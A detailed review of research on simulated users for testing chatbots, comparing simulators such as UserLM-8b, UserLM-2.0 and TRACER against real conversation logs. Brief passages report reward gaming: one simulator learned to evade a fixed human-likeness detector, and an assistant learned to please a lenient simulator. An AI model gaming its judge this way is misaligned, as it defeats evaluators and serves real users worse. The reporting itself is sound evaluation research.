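Liu and colleagues used total variation and Wasserstein distances in a framework called realsim. They chose about 1,000 English dialogues from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user sent at least four messages about a single task. The dialogues cover 16 domains, including cybersecurity, mental health, poetry and job applications. GPT-4o mini summarised each user's task in under 20 words, and simulators then pursued the same task with an assistant.

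The researchers compared real and simulated dialogues on eight dimensions:

- what the user asks for in each message (intent)
- feedback to the assistant
- emotion
- personal information the user reveals
- what the user seems to know
- length
- readability and variety of vocabulary
- errors in grammar and spelling

They tested seven simulators. One was UserLM, which its developers had trained on WildChat messages. The other six came from running GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 each with two personas, a generic one ("a human user") and an "informed" one written for the task, such as a person recently diagnosed with diabetes. The last three columns of the table give total variation distances from real users.

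| Simulator | Words per conversation | Messages per conversation | Intent | Feedback | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 7.0 | | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 4.3 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 5.2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 7.0 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini, informed | 524 | 6.3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
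| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 5.0 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 7.0 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.92 |

Real users wrote about 21 words per message, while GPT-5.2 with an informed persona wrote 300. The prompt for these models already included a warning that people make typos, "tend to be lazy because typing requires effort" and spread information over several messages, along with an instruction not to overdo these habits. A mild style instruction like this evidently wasn't enough to make the messages as short as real ones.

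The informed personas made conversations longer and widened the gap between simulators and real users in how much personal information they revealed. A model told to play a newly diagnosed patient has more details to mention, and it seems to mention them whether or not the task requires it.

UserLM came closest to real users on most dimensions, but it erred in the opposite direction on length, writing too little. Liu and colleagues followed its developers' advice and made it try again whenever a message had fewer than 3 or more than 25 words. Real users averaged 21 words, so they must have written many messages longer than the limit allowed. The Wasserstein distance for words per conversation was 60.4, almost exactly the difference between the two averages, which indicates that UserLM's conversations were shorter across nearly the whole range, not just among the longest. Its vocabulary was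 also much less varied than real users', while the prompted simulators' was more varied.

### A query mix that shifts during the conversation

Each simulator had the same tasks as the real users but broke them down differently. Real users most often asked for facts or new content. Simulated users more often asked for guidance on how to do something, or for analysis. In the job-application dialogues, for example, real users asked the assistant to write or edit a résumé, while users simulated by GPT-4o mini tended to ask how to improve one.

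A developer can choose task intents in the right proportions and still get the wrong query mix. If 30 of 100 simulated users want a piece of writing but half of them spend the conversation asking for advice about it, the test measures the assistant's advice more than its writing. To catch this, the developer has to label every message the simulator writes as well as the tasks it received.

Real users also behave differently from one domain to another, and the simulators reproduced these differences unevenly. Liu and colleagues correlated real and simulated conversation lengths across the 16 domains. The correlation was 0.42 for UserLM and about zero for GPT-4o mini with a generic persona, so GPT-4o mini's conversation lengths would not help a developer predict which domains produce longer conversations with real users. UserLM did worse on emotion. It did not reproduce real users' tendency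 to express sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names.

The number of messages is less informative, because the researchers forced every simulator to continue to its fourth message and stopped it after the tenth.

### Twenty-four simulators and a floor

Realsim's categories come from the researchers, so it can only find differences they thought to look for. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) derives its categories from the data instead.

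Researchers took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had simulators pursue the same goals. A language model then described each user's behaviour without mentioning the topic. The description had six facets: how the user makes requests, how they respond to the assistant, what background they give, their communication style, and two standard schemes for labelling what each message does, such as informing, rejecting or thanking. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. The researchers grouped these lists into 500 clusters and compared the share of real conversations in each cluster with the share of simulated ones.

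To test whether the clusters were meaningful, the study asked 15 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The researchers also measured the divergence between two groups of real users, matching each conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. This gives a floor that even an excellent simulator would be unlikely to beat. The table lists Jensen–Shannon divergences for the floor, some of the 24 simulators and some combinations of two simulators.

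| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

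The best single simulator's distance from real users was about nine times the floor for coding and about 20 times the floor for writing. Larger models were not consistently better. Both tasks require the assistant to produce something, so the study provides no evidence about question-answering requests.

Simulated users differed from real ones much more in style than in what they requested. On the coding task, GPT-5.4's divergence was 0.16 for requests and 0.42 for communication style. Mehri and colleagues also looked at the clusters in which real or simulated users dominated, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed terse, businesslike exchanges and authoritative commands, and added enthusiasm, gratitude, greetings and farewells.

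This supports asking a simulator for some short, command-like messages, but not only those, since real users send them and an ordinary prompt produces too few. A batch that was 95% terse would be missing other behaviour that real users show.

UserLM-8b's backward divergence was higher than its forward divergence on both tasks (0.388 versus 0.328 for coding), which suggests that it invented behaviour more than it left behaviour out. The size of these two figures is hard to interpret because smoothing must have shrunk them considerably. Without smoothing, their average would be at least twice the Jensen–Shannon figure, but it is only about the same.

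### Combining simulators

The last three rows of the table come from an experiment in which a program picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together came closer to real users than either did alone. If one simulator writes mostly short messages and another mostly long ones, a mixture covers more of the range of real message lengths than either does.

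Mathematically, a mixture should never score worse than the average of its two parts, but it is useful only if it beats the better one. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved too much alike for that, and their mixture was worse than Gemma alone. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, far less than the distance from any of them to real users, so adding a second or third model doesn't guarantee variety. The gains from mixing were also small. For writing, even the best combination's distance from real users was about 20 times the floor.

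Part of the gap may come from the assistants rather than the simulators. The real users talked to versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and later, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. People write differently to an assistant that keeps making mistakes. The floor doesn't account for this because both groups of real users had talked to the older assistants.

### Reactions to a helpful and an unhelpful assistant

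A simulator may match a log well and still react unrealistically to an assistant that isn't in the log. This matters because developers mostly use simulators to test new assistants. To study the problem, a team at Google recorded how people respond to a good assistant and to a deliberately bad one.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, collected 4,146 conversations from 897 paid participants, who shopped for clothes and shoes as if for themselves. A program sent about 80% of the tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to an unhelpful one, without telling participants which they had. The unhelpful assistant had a weaker search system, subtly misread keywords, returned to questions the user had already answered and inserted "fun facts". Afterwards, participants reviewed each turn and reported how they had felt. Reports of frustration rose from 6% with the helpful assistant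 to 16% with the unhelpful one, and reports of satisfaction fell from 38% to 23%.

The researchers then tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which included the line "Real users are usually not verbose". The second also received three similar human conversations as examples at every turn. The third was trained on the human conversations. In the most demanding test, which Meshi and colleagues call counterfactual validation, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the helpful assistant, and the simulators then talked to the unhelpful one.

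The table shows how much each simulator differed from people in conversations with the unhelpful assistant, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between the shares of real and simulated conversations that fall at or below any given value, and it runs from 0 to 1.

| | Prompt only | With examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
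| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Stating preferences | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

For comparison, two groups of people who used the helpful assistant differed by at most 0.095 on any measure. The simulators with human data were closer to people than the prompted one on most of the 11 measures, though not on greetings and thanks. Like people, they also became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations. In Google's summary of the research, Meshi and Goldman (2026) say the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the unhelpful assistant.

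The prompted simulator's error on words was 0.461 with the helpful assistant and 0.755 with the unhelpful one, although the instruction about brevity was the same. A developer who adjusts that instruction until the messages look right with one assistant can't assume they will look right with another. When a simulator's errors differ between assistants, the assistants' rankings can change.

With the unhelpful assistant, the model trained only on helpful conversations was closer to people on eight of the 11 measures than a model trained on both helpful and unhelpful ones. This is puzzling, because more relevant data should have helped. Some of the differences between simulators may therefore come from chance in training, but the study has no repeated training runs to test this.

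Examples helped less in Huang's study of the GPT-based simulator that pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements. Showing it real replies from similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still reacted almost identically to challenges and endorsements. Comparing only overall rates would have shown an improvement without revealing this fault. Meshi and colleagues gave their simulator whole conversations instead of single replies, which may be why their examples worked better.

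### What the reference log and the labels leave out

A resemblance score is only as good as the real messages used to compute it. Realsim and the 24-simulator comparison both rely on WildChat, whose users were probably more technical than most and talked to assistants that are now old. Real populations can also differ greatly. The total variation distance between WildChat's and Copilot's users is 0.43, based on the figures given earlier for August and September 2024 and three categories (information, content and everything else). A simulator that reproduced WildChat perfectly would therefore match Copilot poorly. Liu and colleagues encourage developers to replace their dialogues with newer ones from the product they are testing.

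Language models usually assign the labels, and they make mistakes. For realsim, the researchers labelled 90 dialogues by hand. The model found 88% of the intents they had labelled, and 77% of the intents it reported were correct. Explicitly negative feedback is one of the behaviours that simulators most often lack, but the model applied that label to only 15 messages in this sample, too few to judge its accuracy.

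Labelling errors distort the comparison most when they affect real and simulated messages differently. Huang reports that the model judging pushback missed some cases where real users tersely repeated a rejected request. A simulated user who explained the objection in a full sentence would be easier to classify, so the measured difference in pushback between real and simulated users would partly reflect how clearly they wrote.

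Users' feelings are even harder to measure. ConvApparel's participants rated their own satisfaction, so Meshi and colleagues could compare a model's judgements with the users' own. The correlation was only about 0.17, where 1 means an identical order. Human observers did no better, at about 0.16, but the model and the observers agreed fairly well with each other (0.58). A model's judgement that simulated users became frustrated therefore reflects how the conversation looks to an outsider.

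A program can measure some features of style without such judgements. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that defined personas by their rates of specific stylistic features and checked the results with fixed counting methods. Most of the models tested followed these personas more closely than conventional personas. The researchers caution that a simulator can match its persona's style without sounding natural.

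### How the choice of features changes the distance

The measured distance between simulated and real queries depends on which feature the developer counts. The keyword-style queries that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for the Danish encyclopedia have a total variation distance of 0.22 from the real queries when both sets are sorted into five bands of length, but 0.54 when they are sorted by whether each query is in keyword style.

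Mehri and colleagues found an even larger effect. When they compared the text of the conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, all the simulators appeared close to real users. Real and simulated conversations about the same goal share many words, which hid the differences in behaviour. Other choices mattered less. The simulators' ranking barely changed as the number of clusters varied from 50 to 2,000, and changed only somewhat with different models for turning descriptions into numbers.

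Separate distances for type and length can both be zero even when the two combine differently in the real and simulated messages. The developer can detect such differences by treating each combination of type and length as a category, as when setting the query mix.

### Resemblance and correct scores

The same distance can mean a small or a large error in a test score. In the example with 95% terse messages, the distance is 0.55. If an assistant succeeded on 80% of terse messages, 85% of medium ones and 90% of long ones, it would score 84% with real users and about 80% with simulated ones. If it succeeded on only 40% of terse messages and on 90% of the others, it would score 70% with real users and 42.5% with simulated ones.

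If simulated messages in each category are as hard as real ones, the distance does set a limit:

error in the score ≤ total variation distance × (highest success rate in any category − lowest)

The limits are 5.5 and 27.5 percentage points in the two cases. Like reweighting, the formula fails if the simulator's messages are easier or harder than real messages of the same length.

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, tested whether simulators that behave more like users also predict success rates better. They compared simple simulators on five collections of dialogues. In one comparison, the simulator whose actions were most like the users' missed the success rate by 68.5 percentage points, while the least similar simulator predicted it exactly. In six of ten comparisons, the rankings by resemblance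 and by accuracy tended to disagree.

These results are weaker than they look. Each comparison involved only four simulators, and most of the dialogues had no record of whether the user had succeeded. Bernard and Balog filled in the missing outcomes with a formula that depended partly on each simulator's patience and attitude. Those traits had no effect on the simulator's actions, so some disagreement was inevitable.

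*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests the measures by planting faults in simulated users. Simulators replayed real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on things such as web apps and games. The researchers ran each session both normally and with one of ten deliberate faults. Some faults made the simulated user approve broken work, pursue a different goal, ignore constraints or favour one agent. Another, called front-loading, made the user reveal requirements at the start that should have emerged later.

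The researchers applied four sets of measures, each adapted from an earlier study, and counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a set reliably gave the faulty version a lower score. The best two sets detected six of the ten faults, and the set from the User-Sim Index detected none. No set detected the simulated user that favoured one agent, although this fault changed how the agents ranked. Some combined scores even rose when the simulated users accepted broken work. The User-Sim Index was designed for customer service, so the difference in task may explain part of its failure.

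Zhou and colleagues then built their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. They had chosen the faults themselves, so this is weaker evidence than if someone else had planted them. The measures test, at three levels, whether the simulator ranks agents correctly, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps to the goals, constraints and character of the person they represent. The last level is necessary because errors can cancel out in a group. If two simulated users swapped goals, every total would stay the same, but both conversations would be wrong.

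None of the six simulators tested on 351 real sessions came first at all three levels. The simulator from SimulatorArena agreed best with the reference ranking of agents, while one the researchers built from detailed user profiles most closely resembled real users. No one yet knows how closely a simulator must resemble real users for its scores to be trustworthy. Mehri and colleagues didn't measure how the gap between simulated and real users affects test results, and Meshi and Goldman call the degree of realism needed for training assistants an open question.

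## Simulators built from real conversations and replayed user messages

A developer with access to real conversations can replay users' messages to the assistant, or train a model on those messages to write new ones. Neither method requires describing a terse user in a prompt.

### Replaying first messages

The simplest method is to draw a random sample of opening messages from a log and send each one to the new assistant. The sample keeps features that a prompted simulator tends to lose, such as pasted essays, typing errors, fragments and the spread of message lengths. It also matches the log's query mix, and its share of messages that are both terse and content requests, without anyone having to count them.

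Copied templates need to be removed from the log first. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports that one template appeared in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. Suh and colleagues removed conversations whose opening contained a very common run of seven words, and lost about three-quarters of the English conversations in a later release. Cleaning can also change the query mix, since people probably paste templates for some tasks more than for others.

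A log of what users typed may not include the file or web page they were asking about, which makes the task impossible to repeat. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed whole sessions with coding agents, but could use only 65 of the 109 sessions in one public collection. Each session had to show what the user wanted, contain at least one objection to the agent's work, and be repeatable without outside resources such as web pages. Sessions selected this way are no longer a random sample.

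Replay also exposes users' words to a new model and perhaps to an outside grader. *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of how people use AI agents, took its internal logs only from users who had opted in, and anonymised them at collection. This protects users, but those who opt in may differ from those who don't, and replacing details with placeholders alters the messages slightly. *UserSWE* (2026) exposes less of what users wrote because its simulator relies on statistics from 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant, covering how sessions open and which kind of message tends to follow another. The paper leaves the phrasing of requests to future versions.

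Logs such as WildChat also become outdated, because people may ask newer assistants for different things. A newer assistant may have been trained on a public log, which could make the logged messages easier for it than new ones.

### Why later messages don't fit a new assistant

First messages leave out much of what people do with agents. *PersonaForge* found that 75.9% of 16,000 sessions had at least two user messages, and the median was ten. But a recorded second message responds to what the original assistant did. For example, a complaint that the agent saved a code change too early makes no sense if the new agent waited.

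*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) alters the assistant's side of recorded conversations but keeps the user's messages fixed, so its results can't show how the user would have adapted. Keeping the messages fixed may have little effect on an average score. In *TurnFlow* (2026), assistants passed 35.0% of 200 test cases when the user's messages came from an earlier run and 36.5% when a simulator reacted to each reply, a difference of three cases. However, the reused messages came from simulated users, who may vary less from run to run than people do.

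A simulator can use a recorded conversation without repeating it word for word. For each session, Kim and colleagues had a language model list what the user wanted, what they would accept, and what prompted each request. The simulator checks the new agent's work against this list and replies in the user's style, so it complains about an early change only if the agent makes one.

The study compared this simulator with three others. One sent the recorded messages in order but chose when to send each. Another played a terse colleague who revealed requirements one at a time, and the third had only the list of requirements. A language model rated how closely each simulated reply matched the real one. In a second test, one agent avoided the actions the real user had objected to, while another repeated them. If the simulator reacts to what the agent does, the first agent should usually score higher.

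| Simulator | Similarity to the real reply (0–100) | Careful agent's win rate (50% = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 26.3 | 55.1% |
| Terse colleague | 35.0 | 50.6% |
| Recorded messages, flexible timing | 51.3 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3% |

Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was significantly above chance. The recorded messages sounded almost as realistic as SWE-WhatIf's, but none of them fitted when the new agent did something unexpected, so the simulator replaying them mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. The terse-colleague simulator did no better than chance at telling the two agents apart. In 52.2% of SWE-WhatIf's replays, however, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never wanted.

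*DQA* (2026) combines replay and simulation for IT support. It starts from real conversations, then has a model play the customer. Fixed rules determine what happens when the customer tries a repair, such as a restart that doesn't help. These rules prevent the simulator from inventing a different fault halfway through.

### Training a model on the user's side

Unlike replay, a trained simulator can write messages for tasks that aren't in the log. UserLM-8b, which Microsoft released in 2025, is the best-known example. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues describe how they made it:

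1. They took 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336.
2. They assigned each user to training, validation or testing, so that they never tested the model on someone whose messages it had learned from.
3. GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote a short task intent that gave the user's goal without the details.
4. They reversed the usual training. An assistant learns to predict the assistant's replies, but this model learned to predict the user's messages from the task intent and the conversation so far. A conversation with three user messages provides four examples, because after the last reply the model has to predict a marker meaning that the user has left.
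5. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on about a million of these examples. This took 227 hours on four graphics processors.

Suh and colleagues, who used almost the same method, give a training example in which the user's intent is to convert a website into a PDF. The user opens with "To make the following website as an PDF" but gives no website. After receiving a list of instructions, the user asks "Can you do that for me?" The assistant apologises and the user leaves. A model trained on thousands of such conversations learns to make grammatical errors, omit details and leave without replying.

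The simulator needs a vague task intent. With no intent, a developer can't steer it towards a task, and with a fully detailed one, the simulator just copies it out. Naous and colleagues also got better results from the original Llama model than from the version trained as an assistant. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, rated messages from the original model 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 57% for the assistant version. Assistant habits seem hard to remove once a model has learned them.

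### How realistic UserLM-8b is

One test of a trained simulator is how well it predicts what real users wrote next. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × sum over tokens of log P(token | everything before it))

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 and the best prompted assistant had 20.8.

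The researchers also compared the messages that the models wrote:

| Test (0–100) | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the task intent | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending when the real user did | 1.4 | 63.5 | |
| Likelihood of being human, according to Pangram | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | |
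| Sticking to the original request | 71.0 | 94.7 | |

In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. When playing the user, GPT-4o left that role and tried to answer in about 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

As the assistant in conversations about 65 maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues describe the lower figure as a more realistic estimate, but they did not run the same tasks with human users, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the score GPT-4o would get with them.

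Some of the 17-point drop probably comes from missing facts, added demands and enforced short messages rather than from natural phrasing. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain Python functions, far more often (43.8% against 1.1%). The researchers stopped it from ending conversations and applied the 25-word limit mentioned earlier, because longer messages tended to give the whole problem away.

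### UserLM-2.0

A simulator that sounds human but forgets half the task is no use for scoring an assistant. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, addressed this with a second stage of training. They first trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on users' messages, much as before. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model holds practice conversations, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score is:

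reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + stopping)

- **Quality** is 0 if the simulator copies out the task intent, repeats an earlier message or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise.
- **Coverage** is the share of the task's pieces of information that the simulated user conveys, according to a language model.
- **Naturalness** is 1 if a detector considers the user's messages more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise.
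- **Stopping** is 0.2 if the user leaves after conveying everything, −0.2 if the user leaves too early, and 0 if the user never leaves.

Suppose a task has five pieces of information. A simulated user who conveys four of them naturally but leaves too early earns 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. One who conveys all five in stilted prose and stops properly earns 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. To earn the maximum of 2.2, a simulated user has to convey all five naturally and stop properly.

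The detector is a small model that reads the user's messages and the task intent. In early experiments with a fixed detector, the simulator learned to evade it within 75 training steps by writing fewer, longer messages. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on real conversations and the simulator's own output, half of it recent, so that it could learn to spot new patterns in the simulator's messages.

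For the final test, the researchers counted a conversation as valid if it met the quality standard, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the task and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. The table shows the results for 2,000 task intents and the median number of words the user needed for each piece of information.

| Source of the user's messages | Task conveyed | Passed as human | Valid | Words per piece of information |
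|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 83 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | 204 |
| UserLM-2.0, first stage only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% | 54 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | 59 |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% | 34 |

Real users were terse in that they used few words per fact, which a limit on message length doesn't guarantee. They also revealed the task more gradually than two assistants prompted to play the user. In conversations of up to six user messages, real users revealed 56% of the task in their first message, while the assistants revealed 70% to 77%.

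UserLM-2.0's advantage grows as tasks become more complex. For tasks with a single piece of information, 91% of its conversations were valid, compared with 35% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With seven pieces, the figures were 13% and 0%, compared with 82% for real users.

The 46.2% depends on a lenient test of naturalness, since fooling one of three detectors is enough. The detector trained specifically for the simulator under test gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, down from 25.3% after the first stage. Gul and colleagues say the second stage preserved naturalness, which is true of the overall pass rate, but it also left the simulator with habits that a specialised detector can easily learn. They didn't test whether assistants score the same with UserLM-2.0 as with people, so the evidence concerns content validity only.

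### Why a language model was a poor judge of naturalness

Gul and colleagues tried two ways of rewarding the simulator based on a language model's judgment of how human a conversation sounds, which is simpler than retraining a detector. Both made the simulator less natural than using no naturalness reward.

| Naturalness reward during training | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | 71.8% | 46.2% |
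| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Language model compares simulated and real conversations | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Language model gives a rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Detector trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Reinforcement learning trains a simulator towards whatever the judge scores highly, so if the judge's standard for natural writing is slightly wrong, thousands of practice conversations push the simulator away from real users. A written instruction can't fully correct the judge, because naturalness depends on how often people do many small things, and neither a list of rules nor a few examples contains those frequencies. A detector can learn them from thousands of real conversations, but it has to be retrained, as the last row shows, because a simulator can learn the weak points of any fixed test.

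### Customers who decide whether to buy

A simulated user can sound human without making the decisions a human would. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of people who contact businesses through a mobile app. The businesses want the user to leave contact details, which the researchers call conversion. In the test conversations, 51.2% of real users converted. Among general-purpose models told to play the same users, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 79.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

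The researchers trained TRACER on 8,040 real sessions. Claude had scored each user message for how interested the user seemed, and the simulator learned to produce these scores along with the messages. After this first stage of training, only 12.2% of simulated users converted, even though the model had learned from real users' words.

A second stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the simulator for ending at the same level of interest as the real user and for getting there by a similar path. The comparison allowed for different speeds, so a user whose interest went 1, 2, 3 matched one whose interest went 1, 1, 2, 3, apart from a penalty for the extra turn. With this training, the conversion rate rose to 50.5%, and the simulator matched the individual user's decision 79.2% of the time.

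People who saw one real and one simulated conversation picked the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When general-purpose models played the user, people picked the real one more than 98% of the time.

TRACER also did well on a small test of concurrent validity. Chen and colleagues had people and TRACER play customers with seven assistants, and the two rankings of the assistants by conversion rate had a correlation of 0.955. However, the people were role-playing, and conversion rate measures persuasion, which can differ from reply quality. A language model rated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's replies the best, but Claude persuaded fewer simulated users than DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

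### Assistants trained with simulated users

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, so an unrealistic simulator can affect the product. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues described earlier, the assistants differed only in the simulator used to train them. The researchers also had 283 people work on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

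After training with a prompted user simulator, the assistant won 50.6% of comparisons with the version before this training, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with a trained simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the prompted simulator.

Testing with the prompted simulator would not have revealed this difference. The two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100 with that simulator as the user, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the trained simulator. The first assistant had apparently learned to please the prompted simulator, which was an unusually cooperative user.

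A larger prompted simulator brought no significant improvement, but larger trained simulators produced better assistants. On a benchmark of real users' tasks, the assistant that had practised with the trained simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the criteria for creative writing and 10.2 more for editing, but there was no significant difference for maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks depend more on how the assistant responds to the user. All the data were in English, and all the assistants were small, so the effect on leading models could be different.

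### Conflicting verdicts on UserLM-8b

Realsim, described in the previous section, found that UserLM-8b was closest to real users on most dimensions, and Mehri and colleagues rated it the best of 24 simulators for writing. But UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, below prompted GPT-4o at 71.2. Gul and colleagues found only 13.0% of its conversations valid.

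One reason is that the studies used different tasks. UserLM-8b was trained to continue open-ended chats from a brief goal. A τ-bench customer has an order number, several items and a list of fallback preferences, and has to reveal them at the right moments. On τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored 50.8 for how it gave information, compared with 84.4 for GPT-4o. It scored higher than GPT-4o for reacting to errors, 80.0 to 72.4.

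Some of UserLM-8b's favourable results may also be inflated. Mehri and colleagues warn that the model may have seen some of their test conversations, because it was trained on WildChat, the dataset they come from. That can't fully explain its results, because it also did well on PRISM, which wasn't in its training data.

The studies also measure different qualities. Mehri and colleagues compared patterns of behaviour across thousands of conversations and didn't check whether each user conveyed the task. Gul and colleagues did, and found that UserLM-8b conveyed 88% of tasks with one piece of information but only 47% of those with seven. The results differ even more for HumanLM-Opinion, another trained simulator, which was level with the best simulators for coding in the study by Mehri and colleagues but produced only 0.2% valid conversations by Gul and colleagues' standard.

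Averages over several abilities can hide such differences. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a newer trained simulator that scores 65.7 on a broad index, barely ahead of prompted Claude Opus 5 at 64.9. The best previously released simulator scores 58.8. On the conversation part of the index, MIMESIS leads all the others by more than 13 points.

UserLM-8b is therefore a reasonable choice for simulating how people phrase simple requests to a general chatbot, but a poor one when the assistant's score depends on a series of exact details.

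### Choosing between the approaches

The profiles in the table are descriptions drawn from individual users' messages, as in RealUserSim.

| Approach | Cost | Control over the task | Privacy | Fit to a new product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Quick to set up, but expensive with a large model | High | Needs no user data | Available before launch, with a guessed style |
| Profiles | Needs a log and a model to summarise it | High, unless style crowds out the task | Can include quotations from users | Brings habits from another product |
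| Replay | Very low | Limited to tasks in the log | Uses people's own messages | Poor until the product has its own log |
| Training | High at first, then low | Weak for detailed tasks | Model may repeat private text | Good if its users resemble those in the log |

Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap comes from the larger model's price, and the rest from the many conversations that fail their test. A developer who cares about the task, and not about whether the simulator passes as human, would discard fewer conversations.

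Training doesn't always require a log the size of WildChat. TRACER could learn from about 8,000 sessions because it had to imitate only one kind of customer. But a simulator's training data covers only some assistants, and UserLM-2.0 practised and was tested with a single small one, so it may react unrealistically to others. Privacy is also a concern, even if the developer never publishes the log, because a model trained on users' messages may reproduce personal details from them, as Gul and colleagues warn.

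A developer can combine the methods as a product matures. Before launch, prompting may be the only option that fits the product's tasks. Once some users have agreed to share their conversations, their first messages can replace the simulated ones, and a simulator can take over from the second message, as in the experiment by Suh and colleagues. They also suggest starting from any point in a real conversation and simulating only the next few messages. The simulator then has less time to drift from how people behave, but a test that short may end before a good clarifying question has led to a better answer.
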